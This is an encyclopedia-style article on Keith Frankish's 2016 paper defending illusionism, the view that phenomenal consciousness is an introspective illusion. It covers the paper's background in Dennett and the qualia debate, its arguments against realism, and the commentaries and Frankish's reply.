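# Keith Frankish's "Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness" (2016)

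## The hard problem and the doubts about qualia before 2016

The philosopher Keith Frankish argued in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) that phenomenal consciousness, the supposed qualitative feel of experience, does not exist. On this view, which he called illusionism, it only seems to exist because introspection (a mind's awareness of its own states) gives people a distorted picture of what happens in their brains. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the article with seventeen commentaries and a reply by Frankish, and Imprint Academic reissued the collection as a book in 2017. Few philosophers hold the position and many think it absurd, but it existed before it had that name, and most of the material Frankish drew on was in print by 2012.

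### What there is to explain

When someone looks at a ripe tomato, its skin reflects mostly long-wavelength light, cells in the retina respond, and the visual system detects a round red object within reach. The person can then pick the tomato up, tell it from a green one beside it, and say that it is ripe. All of this concerns what the eye and brain do, and few people doubt that science can eventually explain it.

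Most people would add that the red also *looks* a certain way to the person, and that this look is something more than the sorting and reaching. Philosophers say that there is something it is like to see the tomato. They use the term "phenomenal property", or "quale" (plural "qualia"), for the introspectable quality that supposedly determines what it is like. Phenomenal consciousness means having experiences with phenomenal properties. Frankish uses "experience" to mean only a state that the sensory systems directly produce, so one can ask without contradiction whether experiences have phenomenal properties at all.

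The look of the tomato poses a problem for physicalism, the view that everything real is physical or realised in the physical (as a bank balance is realised in a computer's memory, with nothing else needed). David Chalmers gave the problem its usual name, the hard problem, in a talk at Tucson in 1994 and a paper of 1995, according to the list *Papers on consciousness* on his website. The easy problems, which are only comparatively easy, concern functions such as discriminating, attending and reporting. The hard problem is to explain how and why physical processes give rise to phenomenal consciousness. Chalmers argued that the usual methods of explanation cannot solve it, because they explain functions, and someone who had explained every function involved in seeing the tomato could apparently still ask why it looks like anything.

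A philosophical zombie is an imagined being physically and functionally identical to a person but without phenomenal consciousness. Shown a tomato, it would reach for it, call it red, and sincerely insist that there was something special about how the red looked. If zombies are even possible, the physical facts do not determine the phenomenal ones, and physicalism is false. Most physicalists answer that zombies are impossible, but they must then explain why zombies are so easy to imagine. Zombies are also a problem for people who believe in qualia, because whatever physical process makes a zombie talk so confidently about the look of red also occurs in everyone else.

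### Dennett against qualia

Doubts about qualia go back at least to the 1950s, when the physicalist U. T. Place called phenomenal properties mythological. Daniel Dennett's attack on qualia in *Quining Qualia* (1988) shaped the later debate. (In a joke dictionary of philosophers' names, "to quine" means to deny resolutely the existence of something real or significant.) In the tradition Dennett criticized, qualia are supposed to be ineffable (nobody can convey them in words to someone who has not had them), intrinsic (they belong to the experience itself, not to its relations to anything else), private (no test can compare one person's with another's), and directly apprehended by the person who has them. Dennett accepted that conscious experience is real and has properties, but argued that none of those properties is special in any of these ways.

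Much of the case consists of stories meant to loosen the reader's intuitions. In one, you wake to find the grass red and the sky yellow, and conclude that someone has tampered with your qualia. Dennett points out that a neurosurgeon could have produced this effect in two ways. The surgeon might have inverted the signals early on, say in the optic nerve, which by hypothesis inverts your qualia. Or the surgeon might have left those pathways alone and inverted the memory links you use to compare today's colours with yesterday's, which would change your reactions but not your qualia. You would notice the same thing either way, so you could not tell by introspection whether your qualia had changed, which is odd if you apprehend them directly.

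Dennett also argued against the claim that qualia are intrinsic. Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, summarise his reasoning with the example of a novice who dislikes a wine and cannot tell it from others. Years later, the same person is an enthusiast who can, and the wine tastes different to them. How it tastes appears to depend partly on liking and discriminating, which are relations. Dennett concluded that physicalists had made a tactical mistake by offering to explain qualia instead of asking, "What qualia?"

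### Four pictures of how the illusion might work

Anyone who denies qualia has to explain why nearly everyone believes in them. Dennett began to do so in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) by comparing introspection to the graphical interface of a computer. The files and folders on a screen correspond only loosely to anything inside the machine, but a user can control it by moving them about, without knowing how it works. Dennett suggested that the items people find in introspection are similar. They are metaphorical stand-ins for neural events, which help people manage themselves but don't show them how the brain works. As Frankish reports, Dennett accepted that the comparison fails in one respect, because a screen has a user looking at it. On his account, the brain has no display or inner viewer, but many non-conscious subsystems with limited access to one another, and the illusion shows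 up in the judgements that the whole person makes.

Georges Rey began with people's habit of projection. Because they have stable concerns and stable reactions to one another, they posit stable selves as the objects of those reactions. He thought something similar happens with pain. Everyone has a weak, functional concept of pain, linked to sensory representations of its intensity and location and to how other people behave when hurt. Reflecting on these cases, people also form a strong concept of pain as something qualitative that is the immediate object of the experience and causes the wincing. The weak concept applies to real states, but nothing need correspond to the strong one.

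In a 2011 book, Nicholas Humphrey compares the illusion of phenomenal qualities to the Penrose triangle, a drawing of three bars joined at right angles in a way that no solid object could be. The psychologist Richard Gregory built an ungainly wooden object that looks like a solid Penrose triangle from exactly one angle. Humphrey supposes that the brain makes something similar, a neural state that gives the impression of phenomenal qualities when the brain's owner introspects it but is unremarkable from every other viewpoint. Of the four, Humphrey has the most to say about mechanism and purpose. On his account, evaluative responses to stimuli, which once produced behaviour but have since become internal, interact with incoming sensory signals to form feedback loops, and these loops seem otherworldly to the system that monitors them. Humphrey argues that natural selection favoured the illusion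 because creatures that have it take more interest in their own existence and engage more deeply with their surroundings.

Derk Pereboom made a more cautious proposal, also in 2011. Vision arguably presents a tomato as having a redness that resembles the sensation it produces, but according to physics the tomato's skin has no such quality. If perception can misrepresent all coloured objects in this way, introspection might misrepresent all experiences, giving them qualitative natures that they lack. Pereboom called this the qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis and claimed only that it is an open possibility. Pereboom suggested that it sounds less believable than the parallel claim about colour because people can check perception by moving around or using instruments, but have no such means of checking introspection.

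None of these comparisons proves much by itself. A screen, a trick object and a coloured surface all look some way to somebody, and a believer in qualia will say that this looking is what is in dispute. But the comparisons do show several places where an error might arise: in the access between subsystems, in the concepts people form, in a signal shaped by evolution, or in introspection itself. Anyone who says the error is impossible has to rule out all of them.

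### Classic, diet and zero qualia

Even if nothing has the four features on Dennett's list, a defender of qualia can deny that qualia must have them. Irvine and Sprevak describe this as a popular reply and quote Michael Tye, a physicalist, as an example. Tye wrote in 2002 that if "qualia" just means the introspectively accessible properties that characterise what an experience is like, it is very difficult to deny that there are any, but that qualia in the narrower sense of intrinsic, nonrepresentational qualities are a myth. A physicalist who takes this line can agree that the tomato looks some way and explain the look in terms of, for instance, what the visual state represents.

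Dennett had anticipated the reply, which he found in a milder definition by Sydney Shoemaker. On that definition, qualia are simply the qualitative or phenomenal features that make sense experiences resemble and differ from one another. Dennett asked what "phenomenal" means here. He argued that it cannot cover the physiological features of a visual state, because nobody can introspect those. But he could introspect that some of his visual states tended to make him think about going to bed, and he asked whether that tendency was a phenomenal property. He suspected that the word was only a vague way of referring back to properties that are ineffable, private and directly apprehended.

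Frankish turned the suspicion into an argument, sketching it in a guest post on a philosophy blog in 2007 and publishing it at length in *Quining diet qualia* (2012). It turns on three notions with names borrowed from soft drinks. Shinozaki (2022), in *ゼロ・クオリアとは何か* ("What are zero qualia?"), gives the definitions from the 2012 paper:

- Classic qualia are introspectable qualitative properties of experience that are intrinsic, ineffable and subjective. "Classic" has the sense of "full strength" here, more than "original".
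- Diet qualia are the phenomenal properties of experience, its subjective feel or "what-it-is-likeness", with no commitment on whether they are intrinsic, ineffable or subjective.
- Zero qualia are those properties of an experience that dispose us to judge that it has classic qualia.

Frankish asked what a theory of consciousness has to explain, and whether all sides can agree on that before they argue about the explanation. They can't agree on classic qualia, since most physicalists think there are none. Diet qualia look like the natural common ground, and physicalists had largely treated them as such.

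To do that job, diet qualia must be something more than zero qualia. A zombie has zero qualia, because its experience of the tomato has whatever physical properties dispose it to judge that the red has a private and indescribable look. According to the realist, the zombie still lacks something. A defender of diet qualia says it lacks the feel, which by the definition of diet qualia need not be intrinsic, ineffable or subjective.

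We can remove those features from the look of the tomato one at a time. If the look is not intrinsic, it consists in relations: the state represents a certain kind of surface, draws attention, and stirs up memories and appetites. If it is not ineffable either, a good enough description would convey it completely to someone who had never seen red. And if it is not subjective, a scientist could learn everything about it by examining the brain from outside. This leaves a state that represents things and has effects, including making its owner judge that the tomato has a special look. Such a state is a zero quale, and Frankish could find nothing phenomenal beyond it.

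A defender of diet qualia can reply, as many physicalists do, that the feel *seems* intrinsic, ineffable and private without really being so. Frankish answered this in the 2007 sketch by asking what the seeming amounts to. If it is a disposition to judge that the feel has those features, then the diet quale is a property that disposes its owner to judge that there are classic qualia, which is the definition of a zero quale. If the seeming is instead something felt, beyond any disposition to judge, then the original question arises again about this extra dimension, and the only account of it on offer is the classic one. In a talk summarised in the blog post *Do qualia exist?* (2020), Frankish held that any discussion of diet qualia ends up treating them as either classic qualia or zero qualia.

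If that is right, physicalists and their opponents have misdescribed their disagreement. They disagree about whether the thing to be explained is classic qualia or only the disposition to believe in them, not about how to explain a phenomenon they both accept. A physicalist who rejects classic qualia should settle for explaining the disposition. In the 2016 article, Frankish renamed zero qualia "quasi-phenomenal properties".

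Shinozaki applies the argument to a representative of each camp. Chalmers defines qualia in diet terms, as the properties that characterise what it is like to be in a conscious state, but then argues that they are non-functional and that nobody can measure them directly, which brings back the classic notion. Fred Dretske, on the physicalist side, identified qualia with the properties that an experience represents its object as having. When someone hallucinates a pink elephant, however, nothing in the room or the brain is pink, so on Dretske's definition the quale is not there. One can reply that the quale is the property of *representing* something as pink, which is there. But that property merely makes the person think that a pink quality is present, so the reply reduces diet qualia to zero qualia.

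Frankish essentially challenges realists to say what the residue is, but failing to define something in other terms is weak evidence that there is nothing to define. As Irvine and Sprevak point out, a realist can naturally respond by picking out qualia through examples, such as the feel of silk. Someone who denies qualia can follow the examples and still dispute whether the feel that seems to be present in them really is. This would give the two sides the sort of neutral starting point Frankish thought unavailable, though a limited one, since they would share a topic but no description of it.

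Defining anything through dispositions to judge also raises a worry. A drug might leave someone's colour vision intact but make them wrongly report an experience of vivid red. Most of us would call this a mistake about experience, not a case of seeing red. Frankish can distinguish this person from someone who does see red by the different physical causes of their judgements. A realist will say that the more obvious difference is that only the second person has the feel. The dispute is therefore about whether every way things can seem is, in the end, a disposition to judge or react. Frankish thinks it is, and the 2012 argument is only as strong as that premise.

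*Consciousness and Cognition*, which published the paper, followed it with a two-page commentary by Amy Kind, *Sticking to one's diet* (2012), and a two-page reply from Frankish, *A diet, but not the qualia plan* (2012). Kind had discussed functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, in *Qualia Realism* (2001). They had been forced to argue that qualia can be defined this way too, and Kind observed that to many readers this had seemed tantamount to denying qualia. Frankish's complaint about diet qualia is similar, but he takes it as a reason to reject qualia, whereas a realist takes it as a reason to reject functionalism.

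### From the 2012 paper to the article

The 2012 paper was about what a theory of consciousness has to explain. In the later article, Frankish made the case for a whole research programme, after trying it out on several audiences, most of them unlikely to be friendly, including at the Open University and the University of Crete. In June 2014 Frankish presented a version on a "consciousness cruise" organised by Dmitry Volkoff and the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies, where the philosopher Jesse Prinz commented on it. Frankish thanked people from these events, including Tye and Martine Nida-Rümelin, whose remarks suggested one of the objections that Frankish answers in the article. Dennett and Humphrey gave advice. Chalmers gave the most detailed comments on the drafts, which Frankish said improved the article considerably.

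## What the 2016 article claims and how it argues

Frankish introduces illusionism with the example of psychokinesis. Suppose some people appear to move objects with their minds alone, and nothing in established science explains how. We could accept that they have this power and revise physics to account for it, perhaps by positing psychic forces. We could accept the power but argue that it depends on a known force, such as electromagnetism. Or we could conclude that nobody has it and try to find out how they do the trick.

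He thinks phenomenal consciousness presents the same choice, and names a position for each response:

- Radical realists hold that phenomenal consciousness is real and that nobody can explain it without major additions to present science or metaphysics. They include dualists, who believe in something non-physical, mysterians, who doubt that humans can understand the matter at all, and people who appeal to new physics.
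- Conservative realists hold that phenomenal consciousness is real and that roughly the resources of present science can explain it in physical terms. Most physicalists belong here.
- Illusionists hold that experiences have no phenomenal properties, and try to explain why they seem to have them.

Illusionists agree with radical realists that phenomenal properties would be deeply anomalous, and with conservative realists that science doesn't need an overhaul. They can hold both views because they think nothing has phenomenal properties.

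Philosophers usually call the denial that something exists "eliminativism", but Frankish thought the word would mislead because it suggests that belief in phenomenal consciousness is only a theoretical error, which people could drop along with much of everyday psychology. An illusion persists even after people stop believing it. Someone who decides that experiences have no phenomenal properties still has the impression that they do, much as the lines in a familiar optical illusion still look unequal after you have measured them.

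### Quasi-phenomenal properties

Frankish calls the brain property that sets off the illusion a quasi-phenomenal property, his new name for a zero quale. It is a non-phenomenal physical property that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is whatever physical property typically triggers introspective representations of phenomenal redness. When you look at a tomato, your visual system enters a state with a complicated chemistry, a content (something red and round is there), and effects on your thoughts and mood. Introspection registers the state without its detail and presents it all as one simple feel. Beghetto (2023), in *The Realist Dilemma*, describes quasi-phenomenal properties as the "causal prompt" of the illusion.

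A quasi-phenomenal property need not look like a single property to a neuroscientist. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, might cover many different neural conditions whose only common feature is that they trigger the same introspective representation.

The notion of a quasi-phenomenal property separates two views that can sound alike. Conservative realists who defend diet qualia say that the reddish feel of seeing a tomato is real and only seems private, ineffable or intrinsic. Frankish calls this weak illusionism, and remarks that "weak realism" would do just as well. According to strong illusionism, his own view, there is no reddish feel, and introspection has only the experience's quasi-phenomenal redness to pick up. A weak illusionist can't accept this, because calling phenomenal properties real if experiences had only quasi-phenomenal ones would be misleading, like calling psychokinesis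 real because some people can fake it.

Beghetto points out that saying phenomenal properties "merely appear to exist" should mean only that introspection represents experiences as if they had such properties. The phrase is easy to misread as implying that the appearance is itself a feel.

### What illusionists deny and what they accept

If "conscious" means having phenomenal properties, illusionists deny that people are conscious. But Frankish also defines an inclusive sense of the word, which covers the states that philosophers describe as phenomenal, whether or not that description is right. In this sense, realists and illusionists agree that consciousness exists but disagree about its nature. In an interview, Frankish and Sklutová's *Illusionism and Its Place in Contemporary Philosophy of Mind* (2022), he said that people's lives are full of conscious experiences, such as attentively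 seeing, tasting and feeling pain. He rejects the theory that having these experiences involves direct awareness of private mental qualities.

The phrase "what it is like" also has two senses. In the phenomenal sense, seeing a tomato is like something because the experience has a feel. In the functional sense, seeing a tomato is like something because you represent the experience to yourself, just as the tomato is like something for you because you represent it. Frankish accepts that experiences are like something in the functional sense, but adds that we represent them inaccurately.

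Frankish applies this distinction to zombies. If zombies lack only phenomenal consciousness, an illusionist has to say that we are all zombies. But philosophers usually present zombies as having no inner life, and Frankish thinks this is false of both us and zombies. A zombie has the same introspective mechanisms as a person, so in the functional sense there is something it is like to be one. He thinks people who picture a zombie with no inner life are picturing a creature whose introspective capacities differ from ours, which the definition of a zombie rules out.

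Frankish considers the objection that a creature could represent itself as having feels and still have no inner life. He is not sure this is obvious. People tend to think they see the whole visual field in rich and stable detail, yet they often miss large changes in it, so their sense of its richness may come partly from expectation. The sense of having a rich inner life might be similar. He also denies that the illusion has to consist only of beliefs. It may depend on a great many sensory states and on the thoughts, motives and emotions they set off, and he says that if we knew all about these, we could not clearly imagine a creature that had them without an inner life like ours. He admits that illusionists still have to show how this could be true.

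Frankish suggests that talk about how pain feels can be meaningful even if nothing has phenomenal properties, and he compares it to talk about a play. After a performance of *King Lear*, a playgoer called Lucy says that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. There was no real anguish on the stage, and she doesn't mean the actor's words and gestures, which were not heart-breaking in themselves. She means a fictional anguish, and in responding to it as if it were real she has understood the play. Frankish suggests that everyday talk about how experiences feel also concerns a kind of fiction, though most people are like naive theatregoers who take the action for real. He expects such talk to continue, and advises scientists to treat it as fiction that contains clues about the brain.

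Frankish argues that the whole organism, or at least its central nervous system, is under the illusion. He follows Dennett in rejecting an inner viewer, along with the "Cartesian theatre", Dennett's name for the place where one would sit. Some part of the brain must generate introspective representations, but no other part has to look at them. Many unintelligent subsystems react to them, and together these reactions constitute being impressed by the illusion. Frankish later told Sklutová that brain systems produce the illusion without undergoing it, just as they produce walking without themselves walking.

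In the same interview, he defined being under the illusion of perceiving something as undergoing all the psychological effects that perceiving it would cause, including the beliefs, emotions and memories. On his account, none of these effects has a phenomenal aspect. The definition avoids circularity because it does not explain one set of feels by another, though realists may think it leaves something out.

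### Against radical realism

Frankish wants to show that illusionism has enough in its favour to be worth pursuing, but he does not claim to refute the other positions. He starts from the principle that scientists should not make radical changes to their theories if modest ones will do. The pressure to make a radical change here comes from introspection, which is one species' view of itself. Introspection may reveal a part of reality that other methods miss, or it may give a distorted view of the same reality that science describes. Frankish argues that we should explore the second possibility first.

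Most people would accept the rule that we shouldn't make radical changes when modest ones will do. But the argument depends on whether modest changes are enough, and nobody can know that until someone has explained the illusion. The argument is also only about economy. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), his reply to the commentators, Frankish conceded that radical realism need not contradict science.

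He has a second argument, about what feelings do:

1. How experiences feel has large effects on what people think, want and do.
2. In a causally closed physical world, where physical events have only physical causes, non-physical properties have no effects.
3. The physical world appears to be causally closed.
4. So if feels are non-physical, they probably have no effects, contrary to the first premise.

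Epiphenomenalism is the view that phenomenal properties exist but have no effects. To avoid it, a radical realist has to reject causal closure or find a place for phenomenal properties within physical causation. Frankish supports closure by saying that the sciences of the mind have shown no independent need for exotic processes such as quantum-mechanical ones. Galen Strawson and others accept closure and propose that phenomenal properties are the inner nature of basic physical things, and so are involved in all physical causation. Frankish doubts that this works, and objects that it spreads phenomenal properties throughout nature to preserve their influence on people.

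Illusionists can't accept the first premise as it stands either, since they hold that there are no feels to have effects. Frankish replied in the article that phenomenal properties are powerful as intentional objects, which are the things that thoughts and stories are about, whether or not they exist. He later agreed with Rey that this was loosely put, since what can frighten people is the belief in a ghost, not a ghost that doesn't exist. He now says that *representations* of feels have the effects. This preserves the importance of sensation in people's lives, but it also revises common sense, so illusionism's advantage over radical realism is smaller than the argument first suggests.

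### Against conservative realism

Conservative realists seem to avoid both problems, since they treat feels as physical causes. Frankish argues that their position is unstable:

1. If phenomenal properties are only quasi-phenomenal, conservative realism is illusionism under another name.
2. If they are more than that, they must have some genuinely qualitative aspect, which remains when we remove privacy, ineffability and intrinsicality.
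3. Any such aspect is too strong for a conservative physical explanation.
4. So a conservative realist has to become either an illusionist or a radical realist.

Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, calls this the "inflation-or-deflation dilemma". It depends mostly on the third premise, that no concept of the phenomenal lies between the two extremes. Frankish supports this premise mainly by referring to his 2012 argument against diet qualia, and says only that he doubts an intermediate concept is possible. He presents the dilemma partly as a challenge to conservative realists to produce such a concept.

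Frankish also thinks that conservative realists' theories already lean towards illusionism. According to higher-order perception theory, an experience is conscious when a kind of inner sense perceives it. Frankish agrees that a creature with such a sense might well judge that its experiences had an intrinsic quality. But this would explain the judgement rather than the quality, which the theory was supposed to explain. In *The Result of Consistent Physicalism* (2023), a review of the book, Maxim Gorbachev replies that many people would simply call this inner awareness phenomenal consciousness, and that Frankish sets a very high standard for what counts as phenomenal consciousness. If so, part of the disagreement is about how to use the term. Frankish would answer that it is a bad term for a state with nothing qualitative about it, but a conservative realist could say that being qualitative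 turned out to involve just this kind of awareness.

Many physicalists also defend their view with the phenomenal concept strategy, which says that a feel and a brain state can be one thing that we think about in two ways. A phenomenal concept is one you use to think of an experience by how it feels. It might work like pointing ("*this* feeling"), or like quotation, with the experience itself forming part of the thought. Either way, it has no logical links to the concepts of neuroscience. You could then know every physical fact about seeing red without being able to deduce that it feels like *this*, even though "this" picks out a brain state. The gap would be between concepts, so it wouldn't threaten physicalism.

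Frankish asks what such a concept presents its object *as*. If it presents its object as a bare something, which might or might not be qualitative, we should have no trouble believing that the something is physical, and the strategy would have no puzzle to explain. If it presents its object as a feel, the conservative realist must either explain how a feel could be physical, which was the original problem, or say that the concept misrepresents the brain state, which is illusionism. Frankish added in his reply that the strategy at best explains why people *think* that experiences could be non-physical.

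The argument depends on the demand that physicalists explain how feels could be physical. Balog, in *Illusionism's discontent*, rejects this demand, arguing that if the nature of phenomenal concepts guarantees that we will be puzzled whether or not physicalism is true, our puzzlement is no evidence against physical feels. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees with Frankish that the middle position is untenable, although he is not a physicalist himself. Frankish accepts that a physicalist who is content to leave the gap unexplained can escape the argument, but he would rather treat feels as an illusion we can explain than accept them as real and unexplained.

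### For illusionism

Frankish took the first of his positive arguments from Chalmers, who set it out in 1996 and acknowledged its force without endorsing it. Philosophers call arguments of this type debunking arguments:

1. If causes that have no connection with a thing fully explain people's beliefs about it, those beliefs are no evidence for it, and we have reason to think it illusory.
2. Physical causes fully explain people's beliefs about phenomenal consciousness.
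3. If phenomenal properties are non-physical, these causes have no connection with them.
4. So on that assumption, the beliefs are no evidence for phenomenal properties, and we have reason to think them mistaken.

The argument's first premise is that if we can fully explain a belief without its object, the belief gives us no reason to think the object exists. If weather balloons and tired pilots explain all belief in UFOs, for example, the reports give us no reason to believe in alien craft. The second premise is that we can explain our beliefs about phenomenal properties in this way. Frankish supports it with zombies, who would make all the same claims about consciousness as we do, though he mentions that their beliefs might differ from ours in content. Many anti-physicalists accept this premise, since their own case against physicalism uses zombies, so the argument depends most on the first.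 A radical realist can say that people have evidence for their phenomenal properties simply by having them, whatever causes the beliefs. Conservative realists can ignore the argument, because on their view phenomenal properties are physical and may be among the causes.

Strictly speaking, the argument takes away a reason for believing in phenomenal properties. It does not show that there are none, unless we add that we shouldn't believe in such strange things without evidence. Frankish's next argument is about their strangeness, and it applies to physical and non-physical feels alike:

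1. When a property resists physical explanation, or shows up from only one perspective, the simplest explanation is that it is illusory.
2. Phenomenal properties resist physical explanation and show up only in introspection.
3. People could be mistaken in thinking that they have them.
4. So they probably are mistaken.

Radical realists cite the explanatory gap and the ease of imagining zombies as signs that consciousness is something extra. Frankish replies that an illusion would produce the same signs. The article begins and ends with the magician James Randi's joke about Uri Geller, who claimed psychic powers, that if Geller was using divine means, he was doing it the hard way. Frankish likewise thinks that if we have the impression of having phenomenal properties because we actually have them, nature produces that impression the hard way.

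Frankish defends the third premise with an argument about representation. A creature that had phenomenal properties but no introspective representations of them could not notice, remember, report or care about them. Frankish calls such a creature a representational zombie. So if the mind is a representational system, it must represent a feel to be aware of it. These representations could be wrong, and, as Pereboom had pointed out, we cannot check them by introspection. Scientists who look at the brain from outside find no phenomenal properties, and Frankish counts this as evidence that the representations *are* wrong. The evidence is weak, because a realist who thinks that feels are accessible only to their owner would expect the same result.

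Both parts of the argument depend on the claim that all awareness of one's own states passes through fallible representation. Some realists deny this and believe in acquaintance, a direct awareness of experience that involves no representation and so cannot be mistaken. Frankish objects that acquaintance could not help anyone think or talk about their experiences, because thought and talk require representations. He later described this disagreement as close to fundamental.

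Error may be possible but unlikely. Frankish says that even a *remote* possibility of error is enough, because phenomenal properties are so anomalous. That would be reasonable for psychokinesis, since few of us have much confidence in reports of it. But someone who is far more certain of being in pain than of any theory of what exists will weigh that possibility differently. Balog, for example, thinks the reasons for believing in qualia are stronger than the reasons for physicalism, and would give up physicalism if she had to choose.

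### The illusion problem

Frankish acknowledges that he has no detailed theory of how the illusion arises. The illusion problem, as he calls it, is to explain why experiences seem to have phenomenal properties, and why the impression is so strong, if they have none. Illusionists can't explain this by appealing to introspective states that have phenomenal properties themselves, since that would reintroduce what they deny. They have to explain in broadly functional terms what introspective states represent and how they come to represent it.

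Frankish lists options for an illusionist theory. Introspection might lead straight to judgements about feels, or it might first produce something like a perception of one's own sensory states. It might be sensitive only to what those states represent, or also to the neural activity that carries the content. The associations and emotions that a sight or sound evokes might contribute to the illusion or play no part in it. The brain might monitor its sensory states constantly or only occasionally. Vision might even attribute an illusory phenomenal red to a tomato itself. Frankish expects researchers to choose among such hypotheses with evidence from psychology and neuroscience, and thinks the problem is "not easy but not impossibly hard".

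Gorbachev complains that the article never makes clear what phenomenal consciousness would be if it were not an illusion. Frankish lists the features that people ascribe to it, but a theory of the illusion has to say exactly which features introspection misrepresents experiences as having, and a list of disputed features leaves that vague. Nine years later, in *Illusionism and the distortion thesis*, Gorbachev and Frankish (2025) reported that illusionists still had not agreed on how introspection distorts experience. They described eight possible patterns of distortion and did not argue for any one of them.

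## The seventeen commentaries, Frankish's reply and the 2017 book

The article appeared in volume 23, numbers 11–12, of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. According to the contents list of the publisher, Imprint Academic, it follows a two-page introduction, also by Frankish, and precedes the commentaries, which are ordered alphabetically by author. Frankish's reply, *Not Disillusioned*, closes the issue and at 34 pages is its longest piece. He also edited the 2017 book, which has the same title as the article and which Gorbachev reviewed.

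In the reply, Frankish sorts the commentators into four groups:

- Advocates add arguments for illusionism: Daniel Dennett, Jay Garfield, Georges Rey, Amber Ross and James Tartaglia.
- Explorers develop the view or test it against evidence: Michael Graziano, François Kammerer, Derk Pereboom, and Nicole Marinsek with Michael Gazzaniga.
- Sceptics have reservations but don't reject it outright: Susan Blackmore, Nicholas Humphrey, Pete Mandik and Eric Schwitzgebel.
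- Opponents reject it: Katalin Balog and Jesse Prinz, who think that feels are real and physical, and Philip Goff and Martine Nida-Rümelin, who think that they are real and not physical in the ordinary sense.

The grouping is approximate. Humphrey, whose earlier theory Frankish had presented as a model of illusionism, is among the sceptics, and Tartaglia is an advocate who rejects physicalism.

### Feelings as data

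Many realists say that phenomenal consciousness is part of the data, so a theory that denies it fails from the start. Frankish agreed in the article that people's reports of phenomenal consciousness are data. But any report can be wrong, including a report about one's own mind, and the best explanation of a set of reports may imply that they are unreliable. To rule this out, a realist needs access to experience that can't go wrong. Any causal process can go wrong, so this access can't be causal, which is why Chalmers and others appeal to acquaintance.

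Frankish thinks that acquaintance requires a strange sort of subject. Illusionists accept that people have what he calls introspective subjectivity, an awareness of their experiences that representational mechanisms in the brain produce. Intrinsic subjectivity would be a subjective side that a thing has simply by being what it is. We could imagine any object having it, as panpsychists do, and we couldn't learn from a creature's reports whether it had intrinsic subjectivity, because those reports come from its introspective mechanisms. Frankish suggests that intrinsic subjectivity is a fiction that introspective subjectivity creates, though he doesn't claim that the notion is incoherent.

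Nida-Rümelin first objects to how Frankish sets up the subject. As he reports, she thinks it is confused to say that experiences have feels. In her view, people have experiential properties, such as feeling sad, and it is like something to have them. *The experience property frame work* (Nida-Rümelin 2018) later defended this view at length. An illusionist can adapt by saying that people misrepresent *themselves* as having such properties. Nida-Rümelin argues that this can't be true either, because if having a property and being aware of having it are the same thing, the awareness can't be mistaken.

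Frankish replies that he can't see how a physical property could reveal itself to a physical system in this way, so he counts the sense of acquaintance as part of the illusion. This gives a physicalist a reason to reject Nida-Rümelin's premise, but Frankish admits that it won't convince Nida-Rümelin, who is not a physicalist.

Prinz (2016), in *Against Illusionism*, defends the physicalist view that phenomenal qualities are physical or functional states. As Frankish describes it, Prinz holds that we know these states by acquaintance, which means by having them, not by representing them. The states themselves represent the world, and higher cognition has access to them. When we use them, we also learn something about the subjective way they present the world, for example that they divide colours into categories. Frankish answers that when we have access to a representation, we learn about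 what it represents. If vision draws boundaries between colours that the world doesn't contain, it misrepresents the world, and we learn nothing from access to that mistake about the inner nature of the brain state that makes it. He also repeats that a feel would make no difference to what anyone thinks if nothing represented it. This is a strong point against Prinz if feels are intrinsic properties, as Prinz holds. It has less force against physicalists who say that the feel just *is* the content.

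Goff (2016), in *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?*, doubts that a datum has to be certain. He points out that seeing a table gives you good reason to believe in the table, although you could be wrong, and says that introspection may support belief in feels in the same way. Frankish agrees that data needn't be certain. But a realist who argues this way has accepted that theory could overturn the datum, and illusionists are happy to argue on those terms.

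### Whether seeming is the same as being

A stick in water can look bent without being bent. Philosophers such as John Searle think consciousness is different, because if you seem to be having a conscious experience, you are having one. In the article, Frankish asks what it means to seem to have a "greenish" experience, where "greenish" refers to the supposed feel of seeing green. If it means having an inner experience with that feel, then seeming to have the experience is trivially the same as having it. Illusionists instead mean that the person *represents* the experience as greenish, and a representation can be false.

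Frankish also answers a subtler version of the objection, which is that you can weaken "there is a green patch" to "there seems to be a green patch", but it makes no sense to weaken it again to "there seems to seem to be a green patch". He agrees that we treat people as having the last word on how things seem to them. Following Dennett, he compares this to a storyteller's authority over a story, which doesn't come from having observed the characters carefully.

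The objector can still say that the illusion itself feels like something. Frankish denies this in the article. Pereboom thinks the denial is inadequate and proposes that the apparent feel of the illusion is a further illusion, in which introspection misrepresents its own way of presenting the experience as well as the experience itself. He sees no infinite regress, because there is no reason to think that people also represent this second layer. Frankish accepts that the proposal is coherent but finds it puzzling, since it is unclear why a representation of an experience should seem to feel like the experience. He prefers an explanation he takes from Kammerer.

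Kammerer wants to know why illusionism sounds not just false but incoherent, which is not how people react when they learn of other illusions. His hypothesis is that introspection relies on an innate, naive theory of how minds get information. Applied to pain, and somewhat simplified, it runs as follows:

1. A deceptive experience of something affects your mind exactly as an accurate experience of it would, except that the thing is absent.
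2. If you have an accurate experience of a pain, you are in pain, and the pain is part of how your mind is affected.
3. So a deceptive experience of a pain would also include the pain.
4. But by the first step the pain would be absent, which is a contradiction.

Anyone whose introspection used this theory would find illusionism unintelligible, whether or not it was true. To state their view, illusionists therefore need a technical notion of illusion, such as a false representation that the mind systematically produces and that beliefs can't correct. If Kammerer is right, the fact that illusionism seems absurd is poor evidence against it, but he has given no evidence that it is true. As Frankish notes, realists can also appeal to acquaintance and say that consciousness isn't an illusion even in the technical sense.

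Prinz turns the point about seeming into a dilemma. If the seemings that make up the illusion are phenomenal states, illusionists haven't got rid of phenomenal consciousness. If they are beliefs, they are too coarse to explain the richness of experience, since people can see far more shades than they have beliefs about. Frankish replies that some representations are fine-grained without being phenomenal. Vision already represents exact shades, and introspection might use this detail by representing a feel as "the phenomenal property with *this* kind of content". He admits that this is only a sketch.

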